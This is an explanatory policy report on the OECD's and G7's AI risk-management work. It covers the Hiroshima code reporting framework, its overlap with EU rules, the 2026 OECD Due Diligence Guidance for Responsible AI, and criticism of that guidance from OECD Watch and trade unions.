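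### What the G7 asked for in April 2023

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, two months after the OECD published the four steps. In their declaration (G7, 2023), they accepted that members might choose different policies to reach the same goal of trustworthy AI. They commended the OECD's work on "mapping the commonalities and differences between trustworthy AI frameworks" and said they intended to support it.

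The ministers also endorsed an action plan on interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI", a term that covers regulations, technical standards and ways of checking AI systems. In the plan, the G7 resolved to encourage the use of international standards and to promote a workshop on risk management, auditing and possible certification schemes. It also welcomed collaboration with the OECD, UNESCO and the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI to develop metrics and tools. The G7 did not ask the OECD for a report comparing frameworks.

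The OECD had already begun the work when the ministers praised it, so they cannot have prompted it. In the abstract of the November report, the OECD presents its own AI Principles and Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises as the starting points and does not mention the G7. The ministers' support may still have helped. All seven G7 countries are OECD members, so it is hard to separate the G7's influence from that of the OECD's own members.

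### The Hiroshima code and the first reporting framework

In May 2023, G7 leaders announced the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the G7 planned to hold the talks in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The talks led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems, which the G7 issued in October 2023, a month before the OECD published its comparison of frameworks. When the OECD described its support for the process in April 2024, it mentioned a survey of G7 members on the risks, opportunities and policies related to generative AI, but not the comparison.

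Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an organisation follows a voluntary code. In 2024, G7 ministers agreed to explore ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, and the OECD piloted a questionnaire to do this. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) includes a plan to map existing AI reporting frameworks and use the results to shorten the text and avoid duplication. The OECD had made a similar argument for interoperability in risk management, but this mapping would cover what organisations have to report.

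The OECD launched the reporting framework at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. Organisations that took part published 25 reports that year, according to Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The current version has seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
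- transparency reporting
- organisational governance and incident management
- content authentication and provenance (ways to show where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it)
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

Some of these themes resemble the OECD's four steps. The first, for example, covers most of the work in "define" and "assess", and the third and fourth cover much of "govern". But any questionnaire about managing AI risk would have to cover finding and responding to risks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the OECD built the themes from its earlier outline. The last two themes also go beyond managing the risks of a particular system. A company could answer them by describing its funding for safety research, which has no obvious place among the four steps.

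### Version 2.0 and its overlap with EU rules

The OECD launched version 2.0 in late May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It simplified the questionnaire, partly to attract smaller companies, and opened it to more of the organisations that build on or use advanced AI. It also updated the content for developments such as the growing use of AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes, which show only that an organisation claims to follow a practice, with free text. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one carries it out.

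Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues count 31 reports between June and September 2026, more than in all of 2025. This is encouraging for a voluntary scheme, but the shorter form and wider audience may explain much of the increase. Thirty-one is also small compared with the number of companies that now develop or deploy advanced AI.

In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with it.

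The second figure is a share of the first, so about 46% of all questions (0.80 × 0.58) align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements. Another 34% or so concern something the EU also regulates but align less well, and the remaining 20% fall outside the EU rules.

The 46% combines strong and partial alignment, so the share of questions a company could answer by copying from its EU paperwork may be much smaller. The figures also do not show how much of EU law the questionnaire covers. One broad question about risk management could count as aligned with Article 9 of the AI Act even if a good answer dealt with only a few of that article's requirements. The mapping also did not measure how long the questions take to answer. If the hardest ones are among the 20% outside EU rules, a company could reuse nearly half its answers and still have most of the work left.

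Ségerie and Salter conclude that companies can use evidence they prepared for the AI Act as a base for their Hiroshima report. They do not suggest that a Hiroshima report would satisfy the AI Act. This therefore mainly saves effort for companies that have already done the work for the AI Act and also want to report voluntarily. The wider savings the OECD hoped for in 2023 depend on regulators accepting work that companies have done under other frameworks.

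### The 2026 guidance for companies

The OECD's work on company guidance was more clearly connected to its comparison. In its April 2024 review of the AI Principles, the OECD reported that the main challenge for governments was turning broad principles into practical measures, and some asked for more detailed guidance. In May 2024, ministers instructed the OECD to develop this guidance. The Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, which had prepared the comparison and by then had over 100 members, did the groundwork.

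Two OECD committees approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026. The Australian National Contact Point for the OECD Guidelines reports that the OECD released it at the India AI Impact Summit. The guidance is voluntary and addresses three groups of companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power or money; those that develop and operate AI systems; and those that use the systems in their business. For a credit-scoring model, these might be the firm that labelled the loan data, the developer, and the bank.

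The guidance has six steps, which the OECD took from its existing due diligence framework. For each step, the table gives an example from the guidance and the closest of the four steps in the 2023 report.

| Step in the 2026 guidance | Example of what a company might do | Closest of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Make senior managers responsible for AI due diligence | Govern |
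| 2. Identify and assess harms | Screen all new AI systems with a questionnaire and examine the high-risk ones in depth | Define and assess |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate harms | Suspend an AI system, temporarily or permanently | Treat |
| 4. Track implementation and results | Commission a periodic audit | Govern |
| 5. Communicate what it has done | Publish its criteria for ranking risks | Govern |
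| 6. Provide or cooperate in remediation | Compensate people for lost earnings | None |

The guidance retains the four steps mainly in its glossary, where the OECD uses them to translate between frameworks. For "define", "assess" and "treat", the OECD gives its own term, the terms in other frameworks, and the meaning it adopts for the guidance. The glossary has an entry for monitoring but none for "govern", the step in which the OECD had found most of the differences. The guidance's introduction also cites the November report for the statement that the OECD's due diligence framework is broadly aligned with other AI risk management frameworks. This is the clearest documented use of the comparison's main finding.

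The sixth step is to remedy harm, which had no separate place in the 2023 outline. Suppose the hiring firm described earlier had used its first AI system for a year before testing it. Retraining the system would help next year's applicants, but not the 90 or so qualified people with employment gaps whom it had already rejected because of the disparity. The firm should try to put them in the position they would have been in without the harm. It might reopen their applications or, if the jobs are gone, pay compensation. The OECD expects this of companies that cause or contribute to a harm. A company that is only linked to a harm through a business partner should use its influence to get the partner to provide a remedy.

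Governments that support the Guidelines run National Contact Points, where any individual or organisation can bring a complaint that a company has ignored them. The contact point offers mediation or a similar process and must issue a final statement, which can include recommendations. A rejected applicant could use the guidance to support a complaint, but the process is designed to be consensual and depends heavily on the company's willingness to take part.

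### Testing the claim to close gaps

The OECD argues that its approach closes gaps in other frameworks, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remediation. Readers can partly check this claim against the OECD's own tables of related provisions, which list 18 frameworks for step 1 but only seven for step 6, on remediation. The step 6 table does not include the AI Act, the NIST AI RMF, the ISO standards or the Hiroshima code.

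Some of the seven also have only a loose connection to remediation. For the EU's Digital Services Act, the tables list the article on terms and conditions, and for the ASEAN guide for Southeast Asian countries, they list a section on communicating with stakeholders. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address remedy much more directly, but neither is specifically about AI. The tables therefore support the OECD's claim on remediation fairly well.

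The OECD's tables may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they sometimes list related provisions under another step. For example, HUDERIA is missing from the list for step 6, but its provisions on access to remedies appear under step 3. A reader who looked only at the last table would wrongly conclude that HUDERIA ignores the subject. This is one reason to heed the OECD's warning that its tables do not establish equivalence.

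The claim about stakeholder engagement is harder to check because the OECD treats engagement as part of every step and has no separate table for it. The OECD says companies should give affected people timely and complete information, let them comment before major decisions, and respond to their views. Few companies could do this for every product, and the OECD concedes that a very large company with hundreds of AI systems might consult at a more general level and keep product-specific consultation for certain high-risk uses. HUDERIA already has a stakeholder engagement process, so the OECD guidance on engagement adds more for companies that have relied on the NIST or ISO frameworks.

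The OECD says that companies that properly implement other AI frameworks can meet many of its expectations. As with the Hiroshima questionnaire, companies can mainly reuse work from other frameworks to meet the OECD's expectations, rather than the other way around.

In the guidance, the OECD also lists the G7's Hiroshima code among the related provisions for several steps, and it suggests that companies ask AI suppliers whether they have committed to standards such as the code. A bank choosing between two model developers could first read their public Hiroshima reports, then ask about anything the reports leave out.

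### Criticism from civil society and trade unions

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that had pressed for strong guidance since 2023, was disappointed with the result. It mainly criticised the OECD for failing to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, and wanted a fuller account, with examples, of harms to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also said the OECD wrote too little about governments as users and possible misusers of AI, and only implied where other laws and standards fall short.

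The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) had a similar objection. It had supported the project from the start, but wrote in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the guidance fails to deliver on its potential.

The OECD uses "risk-agnostic" to mean that its guidance is not tied to a fixed list of AI risks, so that it will stay relevant as the technology changes. Its "risk-based" approach is a separate idea, under which a company deals with the most severe and likely harms first. The OECD defends this prioritization as a practical necessity for companies with thousands of customers, but it expects them to show that their priorities are credible and that they are making progress against targets with deadlines.

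OECD Watch does not object to setting priorities this way. It praised the guidance for applying the risk-based approach to AI and for covering suppliers and users as well as developers. It also welcomed that the guidance emphasizes engaging affected people and includes aspects of due diligence that many other laws and standards omit. Its disagreement is over how much help companies should get in finding the risks they are supposed to rank.

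The OECD gives some help, but only through scattered examples. Its list of potentially high-risk uses includes policing and mental health advice for minors, and its examples of widespread harm include a data centre that uses too much water where supplies are at risk. A large developer can pay specialists to look for other risks, but a small firm may not know where to start, and a firm that would prefer not to find a problem has an easy excuse. The OECD is right that a fixed list would quickly become outdated, and some companies would treat it as complete. An annex that the OECD updated every year could have solved most of that problem.

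The OECD's case for the guidance is largely commercial. *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, a post on its AI policy site, presents the guidance as a government-backed way for companies to show that markets and societies can trust their AI systems. The OECD says in the guidance that trustworthy companies can raise capital more easily and may avoid the cost of adapting their systems to each region's rules later. These benefits are plausible, especially for companies whose customers ask about AI risk before they buy, but the OECD does not estimate the savings.

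### What became of the 2023 work programme

By December 2026, the OECD had completed much of the expert group's five-part programme, though not all of it.

| Task | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Map frameworks to the four steps | The November 2023 report; wider tables in the 2026 guidance, arranged by its six steps | Delivered |
| Compare terms, look for gaps and propose common terminology | The November 2023 report and the 2026 glossary | Partly delivered |
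| Write good practice on due diligence | The 2026 guidance | Delivered |
| Study how certification schemes align with OECD standards | No such study in the 2026 guidance | No confirmed result |
| Build an interactive online tool | A launch planned for mid-2026 | Launch unconfirmed |

The second task is only partly complete because the gap analysis is unfinished. In April 2024, five months after the comparison came out, the OECD still described this analysis as planned. The 2026 guidance names stakeholder engagement and remediation as gaps but does not explain what each framework lacks.

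The certification study is the most noticeable omission. Several governments told the OECD for the same 2024 review that turning the AI Principles into technical standards and certification processes was important. Yet when the OECD described the next steps from its accountability work, it mentioned the gap analysis and the online tool but not certification. The study could have helped companies decide whether to pay for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by showing how much of the OECD's due diligence the certificate covers.

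The OECD was still developing the online tool in early 2026. The Australian contact point for the OECD Guidelines said the launch was planned for the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026, the 50th anniversary of the Guidelines. It said the tool would help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance, and that the OECD would update the tool through research and consultation. The original plan had been to compare the frameworks with one another. OECD Watch also expects online models that apply the guidance to specific risks and types of user, and it intends to press the OECD to start with the leading risks.
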